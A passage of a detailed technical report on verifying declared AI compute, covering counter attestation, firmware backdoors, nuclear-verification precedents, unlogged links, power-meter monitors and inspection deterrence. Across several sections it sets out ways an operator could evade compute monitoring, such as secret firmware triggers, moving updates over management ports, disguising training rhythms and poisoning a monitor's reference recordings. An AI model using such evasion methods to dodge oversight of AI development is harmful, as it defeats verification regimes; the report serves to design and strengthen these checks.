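| Re-emission | The Prover's ordinary servers | Prover-controlled optical equipment and a second splitter for a Verifier's tap |
| Fault budget | Rules for missing records and restarts | None |

However, a DPU can also leak information by delaying the traffic it forwards, which a passive tap can't do because it only receives a copy. Compromised firmware could hide a key in the timing of a chatbot's answers, and the Verifier's agent could collect it as an ordinary customer. Cleaning the log would not prevent this. The Prover would need a separate device, one that doesn't run the suspect firmware, to re-time the traffic leaving the site.

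## Whether the counters can be believed

The Verifier's worry is that the adapter may miscount in the Prover's favour. Accepting a usage record means accepting that a particular device signed it, that a particular version of the firmware was running, and that the count is true. The attestation chain described earlier supports the first two claims but not the third, because a genuine device with approved firmware will sign whatever number its counter holds.

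If the manufacturer's firmware doesn't count packets that carry a certain marker in their headers, the record can show an idle machine in the middle of a training run, even though its hash matches the published one and every certificate is valid. A bug could have the same effect. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* (Philippe and d'Errico, 2020) describes this weakness in treaty sensors. Cryptography protects a reading only after the sensor has produced it, so users have to assume that the reading was accurate to begin with.

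The Verifier can test a counter by sending a known amount of data through the adapter, say one terabyte, and reading the total. This would expose most bugs and unit errors, but probably not a hidden trigger deliberately built into the firmware. If the firmware stops counting only when it receives a secret 64-bit number, an inspector trying a billion numbers per second would need up to 585 years to try them all.

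### Who could falsify the count

The server's administrator is the easiest potential cheat to stop. An administrator can reset or forge the counters on a server's GPUs, but not those on a DPU that the server can't manage. Amazon's Nitro system, which *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* takes as a model, already relies on this kind of separation, using a network card to isolate the virtual machines that customers rent. But Amazon owns both the card and the server, so Nitro protects Amazon from its customers, whereas a Verifier needs protection from the owner.

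The owner can open the machine and tamper with its hardware. In one common attack on secure boot, the attacker replaces the firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage as it checks the signature, so that the check wrongly passes. The firmware measurement should still expose the replacement, unless the attacker also disrupts the hashing or extracts the signing key. Researchers have already broken several makers' attestation hardware, and Monfared and colleagues note that NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode is not meant to withstand advanced physical attacks. Cankaya points out that an owner can also practise in secret on identical equipment and touch the monitored devices only once the attack works reliably.

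A larger hidden job is harder to conceal, however, because the owner must tamper with more adapters. Suppose a job needs false counts from 2,000 of a site's 10,000 adapters. If tampering leaves visible marks and inspectors examine 20 adapters at random, they have about a 1 per cent chance (0.8<sup>20</sup>) of missing every altered one.

Petrie and Aarne would put the verification hardware in a sealed enclosure to make such marks hard to avoid. Its wall could contain a conductive mesh, and the device could derive its secret key from the mesh's electrical properties. Drilling through the wall would change the mesh and destroy the key. When they wrote in 2025, only four devices on sale had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, but Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures,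 at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

A dishonest manufacturer could build a false count into the firmware or the circuits, without needing to open the device. Baker and colleagues note that hardware-security research often assumes an untrusted factory but an honest designer. If the designer is also suspect, the Verifier has to establish that the finished chip matches its published design and that the design has no backdoor. A laboratory can check the match by removing a chip's layers one at a time and scanning each with an electron microscope. A modern chip can have 100 layers, so Baker and colleagues suggest stripping many copies at once, each to a different layer, which is faster but destroys more chips.

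The manufacturer may also be the Prover. Petrie and Aarne report that Amazon fits its own network adapters to NVIDIA's rack-sized systems. If Amazon had to submit usage records for those racks, even a domestic regulator could not treat it as a neutral manufacturer.

Finally, a government could put pressure on the maker. Cankaya thinks rival states are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to resist pressure from foreign governments, let alone their own. Suppose the United States and China signed a treaty under which both used NVIDIA adapters. When China checked an American cluster, it would have reason to doubt the counts, because NVIDIA is subject to the Prover's government. When the United States checked a Chinese cluster, NVIDIA would be subject to the Verifier's government, so the United States could trust the counts more, but China would have reason to fear the leaks described in the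 last section. If the adapters came from a Chinese maker, the United States would have both concerns instead.

### The nuclear precedent

Cankaya argues that rival states cannot both trust a complex chip. He says arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and failed with anything beyond extremely simple custom chips. He also quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

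The nuclear literature mostly supports him. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reviews information barriers, devices that measure the radiation from a warhead but show only whether it passes, because the full measurement could reveal the weapon's design. The host must be sure that the device leaks nothing else, and the inspector must be sure that the host hasn't rigged it. In Princeton University's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), Glaser says that an owner who builds the machine and controls the inspection "can design a machine that always gives you a green light".

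Kütt and Glaser conclude that, after thirty years of research, no device had satisfied both sides. Most projects tried to keep their hardware simple, but few succeeded. For example, one American system needed five computers, and its successor ran Windows XP. In 2023, *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* still described the ideal protocol as not yet fully worked out.

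This record covers only the measurement of secret objects, not all nuclear monitoring. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia allowed inspectors to use simple neutron counters, mainly to confirm that certain objects contained no nuclear material. Inspectors checked that the counters responded to a radioactive test source, but did little to check their software for tampering. So rivals have accepted an electronic counter when the question was narrow and the reading revealed little.

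A byte total is also a fairly narrow reading, so the precedent is somewhat less discouraging for DPUs than Cankaya suggests. But a DPU is far more complicated than a neutron counter, and a state hiding a large training run could gain a great deal from a false reading.

Kütt and Glaser tried to solve the trust problem with a much simpler chip. Their prototype for warhead inspections runs on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s whose 6502 processor has only 4,237 transistors. Enthusiasts have mapped the processor's entire circuit from photographs, and its 1970s designers could not have planned a backdoor for inspecting warheads. The prototype could detect subtle differences between radiation sources in two to three minutes, but the team tested it on laboratory sources, not warheads.

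The same approach would be too slow for a network. The prototype takes about 50 microseconds to record one event, so it can handle at most 20,000 per second. An 800-gigabit port can carry about 24 million large packets per second, or 1,200 times as many. A purpose-built counter could be fast and simple, but it would still need other electronics to receive the packets. Cankaya points out that even a device that only monitors an optical cable needs a sophisticated signal processor to turn light into bits.

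Other arms-control researchers have tried to avoid electronics altogether. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) used detectors filled with superheated droplets to compare two objects without revealing their shape or composition. The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* reports a method by Kemp and colleagues that protects the secret measurement with a physical version of a hash. There appears to be no comparable way to count packets without electronics.

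### Can two rivals trust the same device?

Because of this history, no state in Cankaya's design trusts a chip made outside its own country, even after inspecting it. He recommends that researchers give low priority to general-purpose processors and AI accelerators that two rivals could both trust. Each side would instead bring its own computers and share only simple parts, such as glass splitters.

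Petrie and Aarne are more hopeful because they want to inspect a much smaller target. The accelerator can remain a black box, because only the separate processor that checks the rules has to be open for anyone to study. That processor could be part of a modified or replacement network adapter, so that all data between an accelerator and the wider network passes through it. They suggest three ways to gain confidence in the processor:

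- Publish the design and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips.
- Use a field-programmable gate array (FPGA). The factory can't easily sabotage a particular function, because the user configures the circuits later and the factory doesn't know which part of the chip will perform it.
- Install processors from three manufacturers, give them the same instructions and accept a result only if at least two agree.

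The third suggestion resembles Cankaya's sealed auditing environment, in which computers from three supply chains check one another. The main disagreement is over whether both sides can vet a device in the Prover's cluster. Petrie and Aarne think open designs and random scans could make this possible. Cankaya doubts it, because an inspector would have to prove that something is absent from a very complicated object.

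Baker and colleagues take a position between the two. They list untrusted suppliers among the severe, unsolved problems with building verification into AI chips, but describe plausible ways to address these problems with enough research. They say strong hardware checks matter most when the Verifier relies on equipment that comes from untrusted suppliers and is operated by the Prover. A DPU in a rival's data centre can meet both conditions. A Verifier that installs its own network taps can at least buy them from suppliers it trusts.

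How much this dispute matters depends on who reads the log. A hired auditor can mostly ignore it, because an attested commercial DPU deals with most of the mistakes and edited figures the auditor looks for.

The seals and inspections are the most useful parts of Petrie and Aarne's proposal for a domestic regulator. Petrie and Aarne think limited hardware security may be enough within one country, because a company there would struggle to hide a large effort to defeat it. The regulator can usually trust the adapter's maker, but would want an open or independent design if the operator makes its own adapters.

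Cankaya's objection is strongest when the parties are rival states. Nobody has yet shown an adapter that both could vet, and thirty years of work on much simpler devices produced none that both accepted. Until that changes, a state should treat a rival's DPU totals as claims to test against other evidence.

### Counting at both ends

The network already provides one source of such evidence. If server A sends data to server B, the number of bytes A records sending should match the number B records receiving. The switch between them also counts the bytes and can provide a third figure. Accountants use the same principle in double-entry bookkeeping, where every payment appears in two accounts.

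Suppose A sends B 600 gigabytes in five minutes with no packet loss. In the invented cases below, a false counter reports only a tenth of the traffic.

| Case | A's total (GB) | Switch's total (GB) | B's total (GB) | What the Verifier sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 600 | 600 | 600 | No mismatch |
| A is false | 60 | 600 | 600 | A disagrees with both others |
| A and B are false | 60 | 600 | 60 | Both adapters disagree with the switch |
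| All three are false | 60 | 60 | 60 | No mismatch |

In the third case the Verifier knows that something is wrong but not which device to believe, so it has to inspect them. A simple majority vote would pick the wrong answer. The check also can't detect junk traffic, because all three devices would count it correctly.

Each adapter's cable ends at one switch port, and the two ends should count nearly the same bytes in each direction. Comparing the adapter with the switch therefore requires only the adapter's overall total. Adapters usually have several peers, so comparing two adapters directly would require a separate total for each pair, which would reveal the cluster's layout.

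The Pedersen commitments described earlier could keep even those totals secret. If the adapter commits to x bytes and the switch port to y, dividing one commitment by the other gives

C<sub>x</sub> / C<sub>y</sub> = g<sup>x − y</sup>h<sup>r − s</sup>

where r and s are the two random numbers. This is a commitment to the difference between the counts. The Prover can then use a range proof to show that the difference is within the agreed tolerance, without revealing either count.

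### Why honest counts may differ

Lost packets are one reason that totals disagree even when no one has falsified them. Suppose a 400-gigabit port sends packets with 4,096 bytes of data, and the sender learns of a loss after 10 microseconds. By then, it has sent about 122 more packets. Under go-back-N, it resends the lost packet and everything after it. Heer, Ramhorst and colleagues (2026) use this method in *RoCE BALBOA*, their design for an open network adapter.

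The receiver's physical port counts the first copies of those 122 packets, but the receiver then discards them because they arrived out of order. The sender's and receiver's port totals therefore differ by only one packet for each loss. If the Verifier instead compares the sender's port total with the data the receiver accepted, the difference is 123 packets for each loss. When the network loses one packet in 10,000, the mismatch is about 0.01 per cent with the right pair of counters and 1.2 per cent with the wrong pair.

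Most losses happen inside switches when their queues overflow, so comparing the two ends of each cable avoids much of the problem. A switch can also report how many packets it discarded, which should account for most of the difference between the bytes entering and leaving it.

Timing causes another mismatch. If two devices close their five-minute windows one second apart, their totals for a port running at 50 gigabytes per second can differ by 50 gigabytes, or 0.33 per cent of the traffic. Over a day, the same one-second gap is only about 0.001 per cent. Because the proposed records contain running totals, the Verifier can compare whole days, over which most timing errors cancel out.

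Any tolerance still lets a cheat hide some traffic. At 0.1 per cent, a cheat could hide 2 megabytes per second on an adapter that sends 2 gigabytes per second. That hardly affects an estimate of a large training run, but it is twice the alarm level in the July 2026 experiment on telling training from inference. A rule for machines that only serve users would therefore need a fixed limit on the mismatch, in bytes, as well as a percentage.

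Switches that add up updates interfere with the check more. In the earlier example, 64 servers each send a 10-gigabyte update to the switch and receive a 10-gigabyte sum. No data from A reaches B in its original form, so there is no transfer between them to compare. The site's totals still balance, with 640 gigabytes sent and 640 received. But if only one server needs the sum, the totals don't balance either, because the servers send 640 gigabytes and receive 10.

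The comparison at each cable still works, because the switch should count the 10 gigabytes that each server sent. But the Verifier can now match what enters the switch with what leaves it only if it knows what the switch did. In Petrie and Aarne's design, a switch that processes data this way would need the same verification hardware as the servers.

### When every device has the same flaw

The last row of the table is a real concern because NVIDIA sells both network adapters and switches. If one company supplies every device in a cluster, and all of them fail to count packets with the same secret marker, their totals will still agree. A bug in shared code could have the same effect.

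Independent devices make a false match much less likely. Suppose each of three devices has a 10 per cent chance of containing a backdoor that the Prover can use. If the risks are independent, the chance that all three have one is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. If all three contain the same counting circuit, the chance is still 10 per cent.

Cankaya likewise says his auditing computers should have separately sourced parts and share as little code and design as possible. For a DPU log, that would mean buying the DPUs and the switches from different companies, preferably in different countries. Even then, the two companies might use the same design for the circuit that receives packets, so the Verifier would need to know what is inside each device as well as who made it.

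Double-entry checks are therefore most useful against an owner or administrator who has altered some of the devices. To pass the checks, a cheat must alter the switches as well as the adapters and keep all the false totals consistent. The checks give little protection against a manufacturer that supplies all the devices.

### Open firmware and open adapters

Open firmware would let the Verifier read the counting code. The Verifier could then compile the code and check that the hash of the result matches the firmware measurement in the usage record. This requires a compiler that always produces the same output from the same code and that the Verifier trusts not to insert anything. A byte counter is small enough that researchers could try to prove mathematically that it follows its specification.

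The proof would not cover the hardware underneath. Heer and colleagues describe commercial DPUs as "black boxes" because fixed circuits process the packets. Even a fully open program on a BlueField's Arm processors would get its byte totals from circuits that outsiders can't examine.

An open design for the root of trust, the part of a chip that protects its keys and checks the first firmware to run, would deal with another part of the problem. Such designs exist, but Baker and colleagues warn that the Verifier must confirm that the rest of the chip depends on the open part, which could otherwise be a decoy. They also point out that malicious firmware might hide itself if it takes part in its own attestation. Inspectors may therefore need to open some chips and read the first start-up program directly from memory.

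Whoever signs updates could still replace the open firmware, so Baker and colleagues suggest letting the parties revoke the designer's signing key.

The most complete remedy is an open adapter, and BALBOA shows that one can work at data-centre speeds. It runs on an FPGA and handles the RDMA transfers that AI clusters use. Earlier open designs were often slow, or could not communicate with commercial adapters through ordinary switches. Heer and colleagues tested BALBOA with commercial adapters and switches and found that it matched the adapters in speed and delay. Because they published the design, an engineer could add a circuit that sums the lengths of all packets, and a Verifier could check where in the design the circuit is placed.

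BALBOA is a research platform, and nobody appears to have tried it for treaty verification. It runs at 100 gigabits per second, an eighth of the speed of the newest ports, though Heer and colleagues think 200 is possible. It supports 500 connections by default and only the most common types of RDMA transfer. To produce usage records, it would also need protected keys, a signing circuit and an enclosure. TNIC, the research adapter described earlier, could help supply some of these.

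Replacing adapters across a large cluster would also be expensive. Petrie and Aarne note that the biggest cloud companies would have to adapt their own network-management systems and custom encryption hardware. An open design also still has to run on a chip that some company made. If BALBOA's FPGA came from an American company, a Chinese Verifier could read the entire design but would still have to decide whether to trust the chip.

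## Machines and links missing from the log

An adapter counts only the data that passes through it, so an accurate log can still leave out most of a site's work. The log does not cover links inside a rack, adapters outside the scheme, storage and management networks, or servers that the Prover never declared. Omitting one small link or a few hundred machines can matter more than a large error in the counts.

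### Sixty days inside one rack

NVIDIA sells rack-sized machines in which internal links join 72 accelerators. Assume that each accelerator can perform 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, about two and a half times the H100's 16-bit peak, and that a training run uses 40 per cent of this. There are 5.184 million seconds in 60 days, so the rack performs

72 × 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 5.184 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations

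The data that the accelerators exchange never reaches a DPU, so the log would record only the training text going in and the finished weights coming out. This much computing is enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters on about 890 billion tokens, or 1.8 terabytes of text at two bytes per token. Spread over 60 days, that is 0.34 megabytes per second, about a third of the alarm level in the July 2026 experiment.

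The total is about one twenty-seventh of the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A cautious Verifier would assume full speed, which gives about one eleventh. At 40 per cent of full speed, a single rack would need more than four years to reach the threshold, so the larger danger is several racks working together unseen.

### A slow cable is enough

Twenty-seven racks working separately for 60 days would produce 27 separate models. To train one model, they have to exchange updates, and they can do so over any link that the log omits. The most obvious is the east-west network between accelerators, which a log from the DPUs alone would miss. The racks could also use shared storage. If one rack writes its update to a disk and the others read it, the transfers look like routine model backups.

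Even a management network may be fast enough to carry the updates between racks. Suppose each training step takes ten seconds and the racks exchange updates every 500 steps, or about every 83 minutes. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the ring method requires each rack to send about 270 gigabytes per exchange, which takes 36 minutes through a management port running at 1 gigabit per second.

That port would be a tiny part of the rack's network. A rack with 18 of NVIDIA's newest trays has about 130 terabits per second of network capacity, so the log could cover more than 99.999 per cent of it and still miss the port. The percentage of accelerators covered can mislead in the same way. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a log that covers 99 per cent of the chips leaves out 1,000, which could perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 117 days at full speed.

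A Verifier therefore needs to know how many chips are unaccounted for and whether any unlogged path connects them. Network taps have the same weakness. According to MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), they work only if they intercept all or almost all communication.

### Accounting for chips and cables

The remedy starts with an inventory of every accelerator, adapter and switch, and a map of the cables between them. Harack and colleagues think well-established inspection methods could confirm that the equipment and its connections match such a list. Inspectors would do most of their work at the start, then return at random and when the Prover replaces equipment or the Verifier demands an inspection.

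Repairs need particular attention because a Prover could report working chips as broken and keep using them. If the Prover of the 100,000-chip site did this with 2 per cent of its accelerators in a year, it would have 2,000 unlogged chips. At full speed, these could perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about 58 days. To prevent this, the Verifier would have to see broken chips destroyed or keep them under seal.

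Harack and colleagues suggest using "liveness pings" between visits, in which a device must answer a cryptographic challenge every few seconds. This leaves the Prover little time to open or replace the device unnoticed, unless the Prover has already copied the device's key. Cameras and vibration sensors could detect that someone had moved a cable, and they wouldn't reveal what the machines were computing. Cankaya also proposes monitoring who enters and which devices they touch, and listening for suspicious radio or sound signals, since a wireless link could bypass every logged cable. His sensors would send the Verifier only an alarm.

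None of this finds a data centre that the Prover has hidden. Baker and colleagues treat hidden sites as a separate problem from undeclared work at known ones. Harack and colleagues suggest comparing a country's declared sites with information about its electricity network, though a carefully chosen series of comparisons could reveal more about the network than the country agreed to share. States can also use satellite images, intelligence services, interviews and whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, but how well these programmes work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

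### Digital perimeters

It is easier to monitor a boundary than every cable behind it. Harack and colleagues define a "digital perimeter" as a boundary that data cannot cross without the Verifier noticing. They describe several ways to build one:

- cut all outside connections and bring encrypted files in by hand;
- record commitments to all traffic that crosses the boundary;
- encrypt all outgoing data with keys from both sides, so that neither can read a copy alone;
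- combine the recorded commitments with the double encryption.

The Secure Gateway Device designed by Cankaya and colleagues applies the same idea to a site's connection with the outside world.

Each rack can also have its own perimeter inside the site's perimeter, so that data leaving the site has to pass two separate checks. For the 27 racks, the inner perimeter matters more, because their updates never need to leave the building. DPUs could count the traffic at the inner perimeter, but only if inspectors confirm that traffic through the management ports and every other exit also passes through a counter.

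A perimeter around the rack wouldn't reveal a job that stays inside it. Harack and colleagues warn that a Prover could also hide messages in the data that crosses a perimeter. They recommend combining perimeters with other evidence, such as sensors that have their own keys, so that the Prover would have to deceive several unrelated devices at once.

### What a power meter can rule out

Power use could reveal work inside a rack, because every operation takes energy. But the energy per operation varies with the number format and with the numbers themselves. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on an Nvidia A100. A Prover can therefore run its declared work using little energy, let the Verifier assume that it took more, and use the difference for hidden work.

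Let h be the share of a machine's capacity that the declared work uses. As a fraction of the same capacity, the hidden work can't exceed the smaller of

sh + b  and  γ(1 − h)

The first limit comes from energy. Here, s is the amount of hidden work that uncertainty about the declared work could cover, and b is the corresponding amount for the power an idle machine draws. The second limit comes from time, because hidden work can use only the time the declared work leaves free. The speed of the hidden work's number format relative to the declared work's is γ.

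For declared work in 16-bit numbers and hidden work in 8-bit numbers, the team's measurements give s ≈ 2.14, b ≈ 0.26 and γ = 2. The worst case is h = 0.42, where the Prover could hide up to 1.16 times as many operations as the machine could perform in 16-bit numbers at full speed. This ratio exceeds 1 because 8-bit arithmetic runs twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. Every real schedule may fall short of this ceiling, but one that the team constructed could hide at least 0.41 times the machine's full-speed 16-bit operations.

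A meter is much more useful when the Prover says a machine is idle, because h is then 0 and the limit falls to 0.26. If newer chips behave like the A100, a meter would expose the rack in the example, which ran at 40 per cent. It would probably not expose the rack if the Prover had declared that the rack was answering users' requests, since that would explain both the high power use and the quiet adapters.

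Kimpson and colleagues reduced the worst-case hidden fraction of computing to 0.059 with the strongest additional checks, which include rerunning the declared work under known conditions. If the same fraction applied to 100,000 H100s, an operator could still hide 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 30 days. The estimate of 0.059 comes from a single A100 and assumes that the meter is perfect and the declared work really ran.

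### The rhythm of training

A training cluster's power use rises and falls with each step, so a meter may also detect training, even if it can't measure how much. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed a program that follows this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. In simulations of an operator who wasn't hiding anything, it detected training in at least 96 per cent of five-minute periods, with false alarms in 1 per cent. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

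The team tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only extreme changes in the amount of work per step were effective, and the best version hid 73 per cent of the five-minute periods. A day has 288 such periods, so a 1 per cent error rate would cause about three false alarms a day at an innocent site. The team therefore combined the results over a whole day and caught 87 per cent of the hidden runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent. In a small experiment on real hardware, this disguise required 93 per cent more computing to train an equally good model.

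All the power traces were simulated. In most tests, one large job used nine-tenths of the computing power, so the results do not show that a meter at the site's entrance could pick out one rack among hundreds. Metering each rack would be more likely to work. Kimpson and colleagues also note that the program detects a regular rhythm, not training itself, so it may react to other repetitive computing or to requests that arrive at regular intervals.

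### Checking declared work against its current

Another approach is to look for anything that differs from the work the Prover declared. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, from November 2026, Kimpson tested this on one Nvidia H200, with a probe clamped around a cable that powers the GPU. The declared work was answering requests and idling.

The monitor learned only from recordings of declared work, so it needed no examples of cheating. It compared each five-second window with those recordings and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows looked unusual. On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 usable episodes of training, each lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among ordinary requests. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

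The chip was serving requests for less than half an hour of that time and idle for the rest, so the false-alarm rate for a busy chip is very uncertain. Even one false alarm per 8.8 hours would be too many at scale. At that rate, a rack with 72 such monitors would produce nearly 200 a day, and a site with 100,000 would produce about 270,000.

The monitor could also fail because of its reference recordings. Kimpson used one set to train it on declared work and another to choose the alarm threshold. When he left idle time out of both, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle, which an inspector would notice immediately. When he included idle time only in the second set, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms.

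A dishonest Prover could deliberately cause a silent failure by training while inspectors make the reference recordings. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes used to set the threshold made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely. It still flagged over 99 per cent of ordinary training, so it would have appeared to work in a simple test with a known training job. Kimpson recommends that the Verifier control the reference recordings and test the monitor with work that closely resembles what the Prover might hide.

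The operator in the study did not adapt its disguises to the monitor. Kimpson also left out the LoRA disguise from *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, described earlier. That paper's improved classifier caught the disguise only 48 to 88 per cent of the time, although an extra test raised this to at least 98 per cent.

### Records that are missing or do not match

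Sensors and logs will both produce anomalies at an honest site. With 10,000 adapters and an assumed failure rate of 2 per cent a year, 200 adapters fail each year, or about one every two days. The heartbeat records described earlier would show each failure as a gap, but would not show its cause. Harack and colleagues point out that AI chips also often break or need maintenance, so a lost connection is not reliable evidence of tampering.

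If each replacement takes a day, these failures should remove only about 0.0055 per cent of the year's records, roughly a ninetieth of the half per cent allowance considered earlier. Crashes and firmware updates would add more gaps, so the two sides should measure the normal rate of missing records during a trial before agreeing on an allowance.

A Prover could invent 20 adapter failures in a year without the number of gaps standing out, because even if adapters fail independently, the yearly number of failures would typically vary by about 14 in either direction. The Verifier would learn more by asking to see each broken adapter and matching its serial number to the inventory than by counting gaps. If the Prover claims that the whole server stopped, the server's power use should have dropped too.

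Mismatches can also have innocent causes. In Cankaya's system, a Prover fails outright if it can't produce data that matches an earlier hash. If a rerun gives a different result, the Verifier investigates, because the cause could be a technical fault, a false description of the job, or work that the Prover never declared. For usage records, a file that doesn't match the deposited Merkle root would be a serious failure, so the Prover should keep several copies in case a disk corrupts one. If two counters showed different values, that would call for an investigation.

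### From an anomaly to an accusation

Cankaya calls the difficulty of telling a fault from a violation the attribution problem. He cites the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as an example of the danger of acting on ambiguous signs. He wants the two sides to agree in advance on investigative steps that reveal more and more information, until they can attribute an anomaly to error or malice. He doesn't specify what the investigation should involve because that is partly a political question.

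For a DPU log, the steps might look like this:

| Situation | What the Prover provides | What could settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| A short gap in one adapter's records | A repair report and the broken part | The serial number and power readings fit the report |
| Repeated gaps, or counters that disagree | Exact totals from nearby adapters and switches | A known fault explains the difference |
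| No explanation after that | Access to the rack, its cables and its seals | Inspectors find the fault or signs of tampering |
| Signs of hidden work | Data for a rerun in the sealed auditing environment | The rerun reproduces the declared work or fails to |

Each step needs a deadline, because a Prover could otherwise finish a forbidden run while arguing about the evidence. The agreement also has to cover refusal to cooperate. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume that a refusal indicates a violation, and suggest that an AI agreement could make refusal itself a violation.

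### When detection deters

The log does not have to catch every violation. Cankaya, drawing on work by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, says that cheating is deterred when

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain

If a state would lose three times as much from exposure as it hopes to gain, a chance of detection above one-third is enough to deter it. If the state can pass off half of the detected violations as faults, the Verifier has to detect more than two-thirds of violations to deter it. If the state would gain more than it would lose from exposure, even certain detection won't deter it. Cankaya leaves open how large a hidden run would have to be to matter.

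Random inspections can raise the chance of detection. If a violation is present at a fraction f of a large number of sites, and inspectors always recognise it, k inspections find at least one case with probability

1 − (1 − f)<sup>k</sup>

| Share of sites in violation | 10 inspections | 30 inspections | 100 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

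If 5 per cent of sites had violations, eight inspections would give the one-third chance in the example above. If inspectors recognised only half the violations they encountered, they would need 17 inspections. The formula slightly understates the chance when there are few sites, because inspectors would not visit the same site twice.

A cheater can lower f by concentrating a violation at one site, so inspectors should not choose every visit at random. They can choose some visits because of an unexplained gap or an unusual power reading at a particular building. But if the forbidden work takes place at a site missing from the inspectors' list, f is zero for the listed sites, and no number of visits to them will find the violation.
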